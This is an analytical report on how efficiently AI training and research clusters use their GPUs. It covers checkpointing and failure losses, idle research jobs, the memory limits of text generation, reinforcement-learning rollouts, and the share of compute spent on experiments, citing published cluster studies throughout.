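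Lablup's report gives all the inputs. The cluster had 63 machines, each with eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and 60 of them trained Solar Open, a model with 102 billion parameters, in the second half of 2025. Training stopped abnormally 23 times in 1,294 hours, so M was 56.2 hours, or about 202,000 seconds. In the main phase of training, a save took about 18 seconds.

```
T = √(2 × 18 × 202,000) ≈ 2,700 seconds ≈ 45 minutes
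```

The team saved every 133.5 minutes, about three times as long as the formula recommends. Saving took 0.22% of the time and repeated work took 1.98%, or 2.2% together. At 45 minutes, each would have taken 0.67%, or 1.3% together, so the longer interval lost less than one additional percentage point. The assumption that a failure destroys half an interval of work was fairly accurate, since the average loss across the 23 stops was 0.98 hours and half of 133.5 minutes is 1.1 hours.

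Lablup's 2.2% covers saving and repeated work but not restart time, which was the larger loss. Loading took 33 minutes on average, which adds about 1%. A full recovery usually took much longer, with a median of 1.9 hours when software retried automatically and 3.3 hours when people restarted the job. At 3.3 hours, the loss from restarts (R/M) is 5.9%, more than twice the 2.2%.

Much of this loss does not show up in occupancy figures. Training sessions held the 60 machines about 96.6% of the time, but that probably includes sessions that never reached training. Of 104 sessions that people started by hand, only 13 reached training.

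### What published runs report

| Source | Published | Chips | MFU | Goodput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and colleagues | 2021 | 3,072 | 52% | Not given |
| Jiang and colleagues, ByteDance | 2024 | 12,288 for MFU, over 10,000 for goodput | 55.2% | Over 90% |
| Meta, Llama 3 | 2024 | Up to 16,384 | 38–43% | Over 90% |
| Wan and colleagues, ByteDance | 2025 | 9,600 | Only relative values | Up to 97% |
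| Lablup, Solar Open | 2026 | 480 | Not given | Not given |
| Salpekar and colleagues, Meta | 2026 | About 32,000 | Not given | 95–97% |
| Reflection, Beam | 2026 | 6,144 | 18% | 77% |

Goodput has improved at both Meta and ByteDance since 2024. Meta's run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day, which at eight GPUs per server is one every 2.6 hours across the run. Goodput was 95–97%, so each interruption lost at most five to eight minutes of training on average, less than half the maximum for Llama 3.

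Two reports in the table from 2025 or later give a goodput above 90%, but neither gives an absolute MFU, so nobody outside the two companies can work out how much computation those runs delivered. Where MFU is reported, it varies by a factor of three across runs, far more than goodput does. Companies are also less likely to publish a paper about a run that went badly, so Beam, which has the lowest MFU and goodput, may be closer to an ordinary large run than the others.

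An MFU measured late in a run can also overstate the run's average. ByteDance's engineers kept improving their code during two runs on 9,600 GPUs, and MFU rose to 1.25 times its initial value in one and 1.58 times in the other. If the second run finished at 40%, it started at about 25%.

### Why hardware faults hit large jobs hardest

The best data on failures by job size comes from two Meta research clusters, with 16,000 and 8,000 A100s. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, analysed 11 months of records covering 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Jobs on 4,000 chips made up less than 1% of all jobs but used 12% of the GPU time. On the larger cluster, hardware failures affected 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs accounted for 18.7% of the running time.

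A job on 4,096 GPUs uses 512 machines and stops if any one of them fails. It therefore fails about 512 times as often as a job on one machine, and each failure idles 512 times as many GPUs. With the same checkpoint interval, the GPU-hours lost per hour of running grow with the square of the job's size.

The larger cluster had 6.5 failures per 1,000 machines a day. Putting that rate into the formula, with five minutes for a save and five for a restart as Kokolis and colleagues assume, gives the following:

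| Chips in job | Mean time between failures | Best checkpoint interval | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 154 days | 25 hours | 0.7% |
| 128 | 9.6 days | 6.2 hours | 3% |
| 1,024 | 29 hours | 2.2 hours | 8% |
| 4,096 | 7.2 hours | 66 minutes | 16% |
| 12,000 | 2.5 hours | 38 minutes | 29% |

Kokolis and colleagues use a slightly more exact formula, which lowers the last two losses to about 15% and 26%. They estimate a goodput of 85–90% for the largest high-priority jobs on the clusters, which is in line with the table but rests on assumed times for saving and restarting. They calculate that a 12,000-chip job would reach 90% only if saves took about 10 seconds or the failure rate fell to about one per 1,000 machines a day.

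Some observed times to failure don't fit this rate. Kokolis and colleagues report 7.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 chips, where the rate implies 29 hours. A time of 7.9 hours is about what the rate implies for 3,700 chips. Their projection of 1.8 hours for 16,384 chips does match the rate. Small jobs also failed more often than the table suggests, with jobs on 8 chips failing every 47.7 days. Kokolis and colleagues attribute this mostly to researchers' usage patterns.

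When a large job restarts after a failure, the scheduler may stop smaller, lower-priority jobs to free chips for it. These stopped jobs accounted for about 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on the larger cluster. One job on 1,024 chips failed and restarted 35 times, and its restarts stopped other jobs 548 times.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a training run on 100,000 chips has a failure every 18 minutes and takes 10 minutes to recover. If every chip stops during recovery, only 8 minutes in every 18, or 44%, are left for training, even before subtracting repeated steps. Their remedy is to divide the chips into groups of several thousand, each with its own copy of the model. When a chip fails, only its group restarts while the others carry on. This cuts the stall to three minutes and raises goodput to 80%. They measured the stall on 98,000 GPUs, but tested the effect on model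 quality on only 256.

The 44% depends heavily on the estimate that 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes. At the rate Meta saw on 32,000 GPUs, they would have one every 50 minutes, and the same ten-minute stall would leave 80% of the time for training without any change of method. The 18-minute estimate implies almost three times as many failures per server as Meta saw. New hardware and a network across several buildings could explain the difference, but the 44% still looks closer to a bad case than a typical one.

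Running a job on more chips means more communication, more waiting for the slowest machine and more failures. Large jobs can still be efficient because they usually use enough GPU time to justify the work of making them so.

### The effort behind an efficient run

Part of that work is tuning. When Solar Open's training grew from 16 machines to 60, its speed fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second (presumably per chip), and the engineers had to change how they split the model to recover the lost speed. Loading data on 60 machines also took more than eight hours, a problem that had not appeared in tests on two to four machines. Staff from the model developer, the cloud operator, Lablup, NVIDIA and the storage supplier had to compare their records to find the cause, and the fix cut loading time to less than eight minutes.

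Operators also pay for spare machines that do no training. ByteDance keeps four spares for a job on 1,024 machines, or 0.4% extra. Lablup's cluster had three for 60, or 5%, and even that was often too few, because operators had parked faulty machines among the spares. Three of the 63 machines accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training. At Meta's research clusters, Kokolis and colleagues used records of past failures to identify 40 machines that kept causing trouble. This reduced the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more chips from 14% to 4%.

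Good automation reduces the need for manual intervention but doesn't remove it. Meta's staff had to step in significantly only three times during 54 days of Llama 3 training. On Lablup's cluster, automatic retries worked in 4 of 12 cases, and in one case 30 retries in a row failed. Lablup reports that failed retries used 35 GPU-hours, or 2.7% of training time. But 2.7% of 1,294 hours is 35 hours of elapsed time, or about 16,800 GPU-hours on 480 chips. Manual recovery took from zero to 53 hours, with the longest delays at night and on weekends.

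Engineers seldom optimise small jobs this way because it isn't worth the cost. Suppose an engineer needs a week to make a training program 25% faster, which saves a fifth of its GPU-hours. For a run that would otherwise hold 9,600 chips for 90 days, this saves about 4 million GPU-hours, or $8 million at $2 an hour. For a two-day experiment on 64 chips, it saves about 600 GPU-hours, or $1,200. That is less than the cost of a week of the engineer's time, and the experiment may finish before the faster program is ready.

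Small and short jobs avoid most of the communication and hardware failures that large runs face, but the fixed startup time takes up a larger share of their total. Jiang and colleagues found that Megatron-LM, the widely used training software that Narayanan and colleagues described, took about 1,047 seconds to connect 2,048 GPUs. They considered this short compared with a full training run but a significant hurdle for routine testing and debugging. If a test then runs for ten minutes, the chips do useful work for little more than a third of the time the job holds them.

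## Research jobs that hold chips without using them fully

Slow start-up is one of several reasons small research jobs get little computation from the chips they hold. Researchers also leave sessions open, stop to fix bugs, run programs that mostly need CPUs, and reserve a whole GPU for work that would fit on part of one. A job can waste most of its time this way with little effect on the cluster's overall utilisation, because a few large jobs often use most of the GPU-hours. The loss is much larger on clusters where small jobs use most of them. Text generation has a separate problem, which is that chips can run continuously and still do very little arithmetic.

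### Why jobs leave chips idle

Some chips are idle because no job holds them. A team with its own reserved chips leaves them idle whenever it stops to read results before starting the next experiment. On a shared cluster, other people's jobs can fill the gap, but the scheduler needs to know when each job will end, and users are bad at predicting this. Sheinberg and colleagues recorded 7,399 jobs on a Princeton University cluster over ten days in fall 2024. Only about a fifth of the requested times were within a factor of two of the actual run time, and a third of the jobs reached their time limit. NVIDIA nevertheless ranks unoccupied chips as a minor problem on its own research clusters, behind jobs that hold chips without using them. Neither study measures how long a team's own reserved chips sit idle between experiments.

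Researchers often debug in interactive sessions, which reserve chips while they edit code and type commands. In *Tear Up the Bubble Boom*, Yang, Ye and colleagues studied ten months of jobs from 2020 and 2021 on CloudBrain-I, a cluster of about 1,100 GPUs at Peng Cheng Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. Debugging jobs left 77.7% of the GPU time they held unused, 41.6% in idle periods and 36.1% on chips the job never used. In one session the user worked for about three hours, with long breaks, and the job then held its GPU until the scheduler ended it at the eight-hour limit. About 40% of debugging jobs reached or came close to that limit. The true loss was probably larger, because the study counted a chip as idle only if its memory was also empty, so a chip with a model loaded counted as in use even while the researcher was away.

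Longer jobs also pause, often while they wait for data. For *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) logged the activity of 756 GPUs on an academic AI cluster every second for 31 days in February and March 2026. They left out jobs shorter than two hours to exclude debugging and interactive sessions. The remaining jobs kept their chips active for only 61% of the time they held them. For 24% of the time, no program was loaded on the chip, for instance because the job was still downloading a large model. For the other 15%, a program was loaded but the chip did almost nothing for at least five seconds at a time.

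To find out why loaded chips stopped, Lei and colleagues looked at the ten seconds before each pause. In 48% of cases, they found heavy traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine, which suggests data loading or preprocessing. Another 17% followed heavy network traffic, such as reading files from shared storage, and 33% came straight after a burst of computation. These are only correlations, since Lei and colleagues could not see the programs. The median pause lasted nine seconds. The 15% also includes chips serving live requests, which were idle for 61% of the time a program was loaded, compared with 13% for training jobs.

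Some work hardly needs a GPU. To evaluate a coding model, for example, a researcher has to run the programs it writes, usually on CPUs while the GPU sits idle. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, describe a Japanese cluster of 100 machines with eight H100s each. They think evaluation, dataset preparation and preprocessing explain why the smallest jobs there used their chips so little. NVIDIA found jobs on its research clusters that ran on GPU machines but processed data entirely on CPUs.

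Schedulers also tend to hand out whole GPUs, however small the task. At Princeton, 95% of jobs asked for a single GPU, and only 10% of those jobs averaged more than 50% SM activity. Over 70% of all jobs used less than 20% of the chip's memory. On CloudBrain-I, 24% of jobs never used at least one of their GPUs, and 26% of the jobs that asked for one GPU never used it. Yang and colleagues suspect this happens because users set up their programs wrongly. NVIDIA also found jobs that reserved all the GPUs in a machine and ran on only some of them.

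The last cause is code that nobody has tuned. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) analysed 472,000 GPU-hours from two months of 2020 at the Vector Institute, an AI research institute in Toronto. Repeated runs of the same small program with different settings, each on its own GPU, took up 46.2% of those hours. Among the 13 such runs measured, the highest SM activity was 24%. Many researchers don't know how to make their code faster, and the easy fix, a larger batch, can make the trained model worse.

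Mila, an AI institute in Quebec, tells its researchers in *Could my job run faster?* that an SM occupancy of about 30% is good and 50% or more is excellent. It describes SM occupancy as the share of the chip's units that are working, which is closer to the definition of SM activity. On either measure, a job that Mila considers good can leave most of the chip unused.

### What small jobs cost the whole cluster

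Small jobs wasted little of SAKURAONE's capacity. Between December 2024 and March 2025, a single project used the cluster to continue pre-training two existing models, with 70 and 72 billion parameters, for medical use in Japan. Jobs on four machines or fewer made up 86.4% of all jobs but took only 4.6% of the GPU time, so they could not have wasted more than that.

The table gives a closer estimate of the loss by multiplying each group's share of GPU time by the share of chip time that the typical job left unused.

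| Machines in job | Share of GPU time | Median GPU utilisation | Estimated loss, as share of the cluster's GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 23.4% | 1.4% |
| 2 to 4 | 2.8% | 17.7% (jobs on 2) | 2.3% at most |
| 5 to 16 | 22.1% | 42.0–92.2% | 1.7–12.8% |
| 17 or more | 73.3% | 98.4% (jobs on 17 to 32) | 1.2% |

The jobs on one to four machines left at most 3.7% of the cluster's GPU time unused. Jobs on 5 to 16 machines, which included fine-tuning, may have left several times more unused, but the range is wide because the median varied so much between sizes. These figures are rough because a median gives a ten-minute job the same weight as a ten-day one.

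The 98.4% GPU utilisation is presumably the percentage from nvidia-smi, so it shows only that the chips in the large jobs were rarely idle. In unofficial benchmark runs that trained a 175-billion-parameter model on the same cluster, the chips reached 36% to 41% of their FP8 peak of 1,979 teraFLOP/s.

CloudBrain-I had the same pattern. Debugging jobs wasted more than three-quarters of their GPU time, but they held only about 4% of the cluster's GPU time, so they wasted 3.3% of the total. Other jobs wasted 12.5% of their own GPU time, or 12.0% of the total. They therefore accounted for nearly four-fifths of the cluster's idle GPU time.

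Small jobs made up a much larger share of the work at the Vector Institute. If the 13 sampled jobs were typical and none kept more than 24% of the chip active, the repeated single-GPU runs alone left at least 76% × 46.2%, or 35%, of the cluster's capacity unused. The sample is small, and many models in 2020 were too small to fill a chip. The comparison still shows that the capacity wasted by small jobs depends mainly on how much GPU time they take.

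Compute utilisation on Princeton's cluster of 319 A100s averaged 29%, although jobs were queuing for chips. The median wait was nearly two hours for single-GPU jobs and two days for multi-GPU jobs. Half of all jobs averaged less than 5% streaming multiprocessor (SM) activity. Jobs whose GPUs were idle throughout took only 2.8% of the reserved time, so most of the loss came from jobs that used only a little of the chip or used it intermittently, which better scheduling of whole GPUs can't fix.

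The Princeton figures are weak evidence about AI companies, because most of the work wasn't AI research. Chemistry and chemical engineering accounted for 61% of the reserved GPU time, and computer science and electrical engineering together for less than 10%. Some of the chemists may have been training neural networks, but the data don't show it. Only seven of the jobs ran on more than one machine. One of them, probably an AI training job on 16 GPUs, was idle for one second in every seven while waiting for the network. Microsoft's deep learning cluster had a higher average utilisation, roughly 52%.

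Published idle rates differ so much partly because each study has its own definition of idle:

| Cluster | What counts as idle | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|
| Princeton | The job's GPUs did nothing from start to finish | 2.8% |
| NVIDIA research clusters | At least a full hour without activity | About 5.5%, later 1% |
| CloudBrain-I | More than a minute with no activity and empty memory | 15.3% |
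| Lei and colleagues' academic cluster | No program loaded, or five seconds of almost no activity | 39% |

Looser definitions of idle time give larger idle shares. The clusters also had different users, so the table can't show how much of the variation comes from the definitions and how much from real differences between clusters. But an operator who reports 1% idle time and a researcher who finds 39% may be describing fairly similar clusters.

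The 61% active time that Lei and colleagues measured gives a rough check on the 15% MFU assumed for research in the $100 million example. Jobs in NVIDIA's research group averaged an MFU of about 25% inside the training loop. If a research job reached 25% whenever its chips were active, its MFU over all the hours it held them would be 61% × 25%, or about 15%. This probably subtracts some short pauses twice, because the 25% already includes pauses inside the loop. Subtracting only the 24% of the time when no program was loaded gives 76% × 25%, or 19%. These results make 15% to 19% plausible but don't confirm it, because the two inputs come from different organisations and neither covers a frontier developer's whole research programme.

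It is hard to tell from outside whether a large AI developer is more like SAKURAONE or the Vector Institute. On Meta's research clusters, jobs on 4,000 chips used 12% of the GPU time, which suggests a wider mix of job sizes than at SAKURAONE. Developers also test ideas at increasing scale, so much of their research probably runs on hundreds or thousands of chips. Idle debugging sessions would then be a small part of the loss. The other jobs may still be inefficient, because MFU at NVIDIA did not rise steadily with job size.

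### Why text generation uses so little arithmetic

A chip can be active all the time and still compute at a few percent of its peak. This is normal when a language model generates text, because the chip is limited by how fast it can read its memory. An H100 can do 989 trillion BF16 operations a second, and its datasheet gives a memory speed of 3.35 trillion bytes a second. A program must therefore do about 295 operations for every byte it reads, or the arithmetic circuits have to wait for data.

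To write one token, the model uses each parameter once, for one multiplication and one addition. A BF16 parameter takes up two bytes, so the chip does one operation per byte it reads. It has to read all the parameters again for the next token because the small, fast memory beside its circuits can't hold a large model. If the chip can do about 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, it can therefore reach at most about 1/295 of its peak, or 0.3%, when it writes a single response.

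Batching helps because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every response in the batch. With 32 responses, it does about 32 operations per byte, which is 11% of what it needs to reach its peak speed. Training has less of this problem because the program processes all the tokens of a text together and uses each parameter thousands of times per read.

Long responses take away part of the gain. For every earlier token, the model keeps intermediate results (the key-value cache) and reads them again whenever it writes a new one. Each response has its own cache, so a larger batch doesn't spread the cost of reading it. Using the same symbols as the MFU formula, with B for the number of responses and g for the number of attention heads that share one cache entry, the ratio is roughly:

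```
FLOP per byte ≈ B × (2N + 4 × L × H × Q × T) ÷ (2N + B × 4 × L × H × Q × T ÷ g)
```

The top line counts operations for one new token in every response. The bottom line counts the bytes the chip has to read, first the parameters and then the caches. Applied to the model with 8.03 billion parameters from the MFU example, and assuming that groups of four heads share a cache entry, as in many recent models, this gives:

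| Responses in batch | Tokens so far in each | FLOP per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 1.0 | 0.3% |
| 32 | 1,024 | 26 | 9% |
| 128 | 1,024 | 62 | 21% |
| 32 | 8,192 | 12.5 | 4% |
| 128 | 8,192 | Does not fit in memory | – |

The last case needs about 150 GB of memory, but an H100 has 80 GB. These ceilings assume the chip reads its memory at full speed without a break, so real programs fall below them. A chip at the 4% ceiling would still show GPU utilisation near 100%, because a kernel is always running.

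A chip can process all the tokens of a prompt together, as it does in training, so reading a prompt is heavier on arithmetic than writing an answer. An agent that reads long tool outputs therefore usually reaches a higher MFU than a model that writes long chains of reasoning.

The same limit applies to evaluation and synthetic data, including the many candidate answers that Meta generated for Llama 3.

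### Reinforcement learning inside research and final runs

In each step of reinforcement learning, the model writes a batch of answers (the rollout), a program or another model scores them, the chips update the model, and the new parameters go to the chips that will write the next batch. Rollouts take up most of the time in most published measurements. According to *RollPacker* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters on 32 H800s spent about 70% of each step on rollouts, 5–13% on scoring and 21–23% on training. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025) puts the rollout share at 70–80% for typical tasks, and *ROSE* (2026) puts it at more than 70% for models trained to act as agents.

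The share of time spent on rollouts depends heavily on the length of the answers. In *History Rhymes* (2025), rollouts took 84% of the time for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model when answers could be up to 16,000 tokens long. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, the share passed 95%. The lowest figures are 49%, and 58% with longer answers, from *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026). In that study, Gholipour and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on requests that copied the lengths of ordinary traffic to a Microsoft Azure service. The share when training a model to reason is probably closer to the higher figures.

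Rollouts also leave chips completely idle. In the simplest arrangement, training can't start until the model has finished the longest answer, and a few answers are much longer than the rest. *ROSE* found that three-quarters of the answers were complete within the first 30% of the rollout. *History Rhymes* found that the first chip to finish was idle for about 76% of the rollout. In *RollPacker*, chips started at about 80% SM activity and fell to zero one by one as they ran out of answers to write.

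Estimates of the GPU time lost to this waiting range widely. *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* reports that waiting for the slowest worker wasted half of the GPU time for a 32-billion-parameter model with answers of up to 20,000 tokens. *TIDE* (2026) reports a loss of only 12.6% of the rollout GPU-hours on H200 chips, or 8.4% of the GPU-hours of the whole run. *TIDE* compares the hours used with the hours needed at the highest writing speed the system reached, instead of adding up waiting time. The two studies may also have used different length limits and numbers of answers per chip. Letting training overlap with the rollout made training with long answers only 3% faster in the 2025 test.

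Long rollouts lower the average MFU. If the chips reach 5% of peak during rollouts, including the waiting, and 35% during training, a step with 70% of its time in rollouts and 22% in training averages 0.70 × 5% + 0.22 × 35%, or about 11%. With 91% in rollouts, the average is below 8%. The 5% and 35% are assumptions, and Epoch AI also has to assume an MFU for reinforcement learning because developers rarely publish one. Reflection reported an MFU in the same range for Beam's later training, 7.7%, which leaves out attention.

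Final training runs now include much of this work. Beam's reinforcement learning may have taken about 7 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million of its pre-training. For such a model, the compute estimate for the final run depends more on the MFU of reinforcement learning than on that of pre-training.

Reinforcement learning in final runs narrows the gap in MFU between those runs and research. If research reaches an MFU of 15% and a final run consists only of pre-training at 35%, research gets 0.43 times as much computation from a GPU-hour as the final run does. If half of the final run's GPU-hours go to reinforcement learning at 11%, the run averages 23%, and the ratio rises to 0.65. The gap narrows less if research has also moved towards reinforcement learning and generation, as it probably has.

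### What the remedies achieve

Operators can stop idle jobs. NVIDIA built a service that ends jobs after a long period without GPU activity and lets users adjust the threshold for work with expected pauses. It also added a tool that detects jobs set up to reserve more GPUs than they use, and showed researchers how much GPU time they were wasting. These steps cut idle waste on its research clusters from about 5.5% to about 1%, a reduction that would free about 450 GPUs out of 10,000. But this definition of idle waste covers only a full hour of inactivity, and the typical pause that Lei and colleagues recorded lasted nine seconds. Ending idle jobs also doesn't address inefficient use of busy chips, which NVIDIA ranks as a more frequent problem than idle ones.

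GPU sharing can recover more, but the gain depends on the job and the chip. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS) lets several programs run on a chip at once, and its Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides a chip into as many as seven separate parts. Wang and colleagues tested both on small models against their own method, which merges several copies of a model into one program. For a network that classifies 3D shapes, their results imply that either feature raised an A100's total output to about 2.4 times that of running one job at a time. On the older V100, in a different number format, MPS raised it to only about 1.1 times.

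Merging the copies increased output on the A100 by a factor of up to 11.5 and cut the GPU-hours for a search over settings by a factor of up to five. Merging works only if the copies have the same structure, so it suits repeated small runs but not a mixture of unrelated jobs.

Princeton's data suggest that many jobs could share a chip, since only 5% of single-GPU jobs ever used at least 75% of the GPU's memory, but Sheinberg and colleagues did not test sharing. Yang and colleagues warn that jobs sharing a chip may slow each other down, because about 12% of the jobs on CloudBrain-I alternated sharply between high and low utilisation. Sharing also does little for a large language model that fills the memory of many chips. None of these studies measured how much computation an AI developer would gain from sharing GPUs across its whole research cluster.

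AI agents might reduce the idle time that people leave between experiments, since an agent can start the next one as soon as the last ends, even at night. The closest evidence comes from *Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents fixed amounts of time and hardware to build parts of an AI system on their own. Pre-training tasks kept the GPUs busy, reinforcement learning used them in short bursts, and an agent writing software for a coding assistant barely used its GPU. An agent can therefore hold an idle chip just as a researcher does. The benchmark gave each agent its own hardware for a few hours, so it can't show what happens to a shared cluster when agents submit jobs all day.

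Agents could also make it worthwhile to tune small jobs, where the savings seldom cover the cost of an engineer's time. The cheapest agent in *Singularity-Bench* cost $4.36 in model fees. It performed much worse than the best one, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 running in Claude Code, which matched or beat software built by people on all six tasks. However, those tasks involved building new systems from a minimal starting point. *Singularity-Bench* did not test whether agents can speed up a researcher's half-finished code without changing its results, or compare a laboratory's utilisation before and after it adopted agents. Agents may even lower the average MFU, because they make it easy to launch many more small experiments and they generate a lot of text themselves.

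## Failed, cancelled and discarded runs

A run can keep its chips busy and still produce no model that anyone uses. Whether its computation was lost depends on what the researchers did with the result, but schedulers record only how each job ended, usually as completed, failed or cancelled. These labels are a poor guide to what was lost, although outsiders often treat failed and cancelled jobs as waste.

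| How the run ended | Usual label | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Crashed at the start | Failed | An error message |
| Crashed late | Failed | The work up to the last checkpoint |
| Stopped because it went badly | Cancelled | Evidence against a setting or method |
| Stopped because it had converged (was no longer improving) | Cancelled | A finished model |
| Completed but superseded | Completed | A model that nobody uses |
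| Completed and informative | Completed | A result that shapes later runs |

A run can reasonably be counted as useful if a different result would have changed what the team did next. A run that diverges after two days and rules out a learning rate is useful by this test, even if it is labelled "cancelled". A run that finishes normally is not useful if the team had already settled on another design, and neither is one that crashes from a bug that an earlier crash had revealed.

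The test matters only for the kept share. Total R&D compute includes all these runs either way, and how a run ended affects that total mainly because a job that crashes at the start performs almost no FLOP.

### Early crashes and late ones

The best figures on crashes in language model development come from *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024), which analyses six months of jobs on two clusters with 4,704 A100s in Acme, the data centre of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute. Infrastructure problems caused 11% of the failures that the laboratory's engineers classified, but accounted for 82% of the GPU time used by the failed jobs. Faults in NVLink, the connection between the GPUs in a machine, stopped 54 jobs that had run for an average of 14.5 hours on about 800 GPUs, and accounted for 30% of the GPU time. Type errors, a simple programming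 mistake, stopped 620 jobs after an average of 0.9 minutes and accounted for 0.06%.

That GPU time runs from the start of a job to its failure, so it isn't the amount lost. The average job with an NVLink fault had used about 9,800 GPU-hours. If it saved a checkpoint every hour, the fault destroyed about half an hour of work on 800 GPUs, or 400 GPU-hours, which is 4% of the GPU time the job had used. The delay before the restart adds to the loss. Acme's early runs lost more because the engineers restarted them by hand and saved checkpoints less often.

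Some programming errors take hours to show up. Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads*, studied Philly, a cluster shared by many teams at Microsoft. Unreadable or faulty input accounted for 24% of the GPU time of failed attempts there, more than any other cause. Half of these failures came within two minutes, but a corrupted file causes no error until the program reads it, and 5% took 35 hours or more. Jobs that crashed because they could not save a checkpoint accounted for another 16% of the GPU time, and they probably lost the work done since their last successful save.

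### What three clusters recorded

| Cluster | Period | GPUs | Failed | Cancelled | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | October–December 2017 | About 2,500 | 17.8% | 37.7% | 44.5% |
| Helios (SenseTime) | April–September 2020 | 6,416 | 9.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | March–August 2023 | 4,704 | About 10% | Over 60% | 20–30% |

The percentages are shares of GPU time. The Helios row comes from *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1.58 million GPU jobs at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company.

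Hu and colleagues also state that failed jobs wasted over a third of Philly's GPU time, but Microsoft's own figures, from Jeon and colleagues, are 17.8% for jobs that ended unsuccessfully and 37.7% for jobs that users killed. Hu and colleagues worked from 7% more Philly jobs, which could hardly double the share. They may have mixed up the two categories, since 37.7% is also "over a third". The 17.8% is the safer figure, although it may be somewhat low because Philly's scheduler retried failed jobs automatically and treated all the attempts as one job. A job that crashed twice and then succeeded therefore counts as completed, including the time of its crashes.

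The three clusters also ran jobs of different sizes, averaging 1.75 GPUs on Philly, 3.7 on Helios and 6.3 on Acme. Small jobs tend to finish or crash, while people watch the large ones and stop them by hand. On Helios, fewer than a quarter of the jobs on 64 or more GPUs completed, and users cancelled about 70%. On the newer of Acme's two clusters, jobs on at least 256 GPUs took more than 96% of the GPU time. Acme's high cancelled share is therefore expected for a cluster that mostly trains large models. On SAKURAONE, the Japanese cluster that trained medical models, cancelled jobs similarly took 73.5% of GPU time and failed jobs took 0.3%.

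At Acme about 40% of jobs failed, but together they used only 10% of the GPU time, so the typical failed job was small or short. Cancelled jobs were only about 7% of the total and used over 60%. Acme's engineers and Hu and colleagues give several reasons why users cancel jobs:

- The model has reached the accuracy they wanted. Hu and colleagues count such jobs as successful.
- Early results are poor, so they stop the run to save the rest of its GPU time.
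- The error suddenly rises during pre-training, and they pause the run to adjust its settings.
- The job has hung without an error message, and someone notices only later.

Only the last of these is plainly waste. The third can make a successful run look wasteful. If engineers stop a 60-day run nine times, changing a setting and resuming from a checkpoint each time, the scheduler lists nine cancelled jobs and one completed job. If the ten parts are equally long, 90% of the GPU time is recorded as cancelled, even though nearly all of it went into the finished model. None of the three studies divides cancelled GPU time by reason, so the 60% at Acme can't be turned into even a rough estimate of waste.

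Completed jobs can also waste GPU time. Jeon and colleagues tracked the training error of about 2,500 Philly jobs. The completed jobs among them spent on average 62% of their GPU time on the last 0.1% of improvement, because users had set them to run for longer than necessary. Engineers at Acme profiled a job that tested a model's programming skills and found that the GPU was idle for nearly half of it, first while the model and data loaded and later while CPUs ran the programs the model had written.

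### Developers who counted their experiments

Job labels can't show how much compute went into experiments, but a few developers have published that figure. Most publish only the compute for the final run, and sometimes only part of that. *Apertus* (2025), the report on two open models trained on a Swiss supercomputer, puts the main run of the larger model at about 6 million GPU-hours, excluding failures, downtime and slow running at the start. It estimates that a realistic run, with overheads, would take 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.8 million GPU-hours, almost 50% more, and it still excludes experiments.

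| Model | Account published | Share of final runs | Unit | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 2022 | 31% | Compute | Work on other clusters |
| OLMo, up to 13 billion parameters | 2025 | Half or two-thirds | Environmental impact | Most post-training |
| Olmo 3 | 2026 | 17.8% | GPU-hours | Generating synthetic data |
| Moshi | 2026 | Under 4% | GPU-hours | Data processing, some rented machines |

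The two accounts from 2026 give the lowest shares, but the four accounts cover such different things that the table is poor evidence of a trend.

The two OLMo rows come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit that publishes its models along with their code and data. Sources disagree on the older one. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) puts development at about 50% of the total, citing the team's own 2025 account. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) cites the same account but attributes two-thirds of the total to the final runs. The two figures could be reconciled if development was half the size of the final runs, and so a third of the total. In that case, development's share rose more steeply between the older model and Olmo 3 than Morrison and colleagues describe.

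For Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, they give the GPU-hours of every stage:

| Stage | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Share of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 31.5% |
| Further training on selected data, and choosing the mixture | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 2.5% |
| Training on example answers | 300,000 | 21,000 | 7.1% |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 67,000 | 1,900 | 2.9% |
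| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 8.2% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 1.49 million | 17.8% |

The final run's share of compute is highest in pre-training because that run is so large compared with the tests before it. In the later stages, a single run takes little compute, but the team ran them many times. Morrison and colleagues expect development's share to keep growing as developers add stages, each with its own settings to search.

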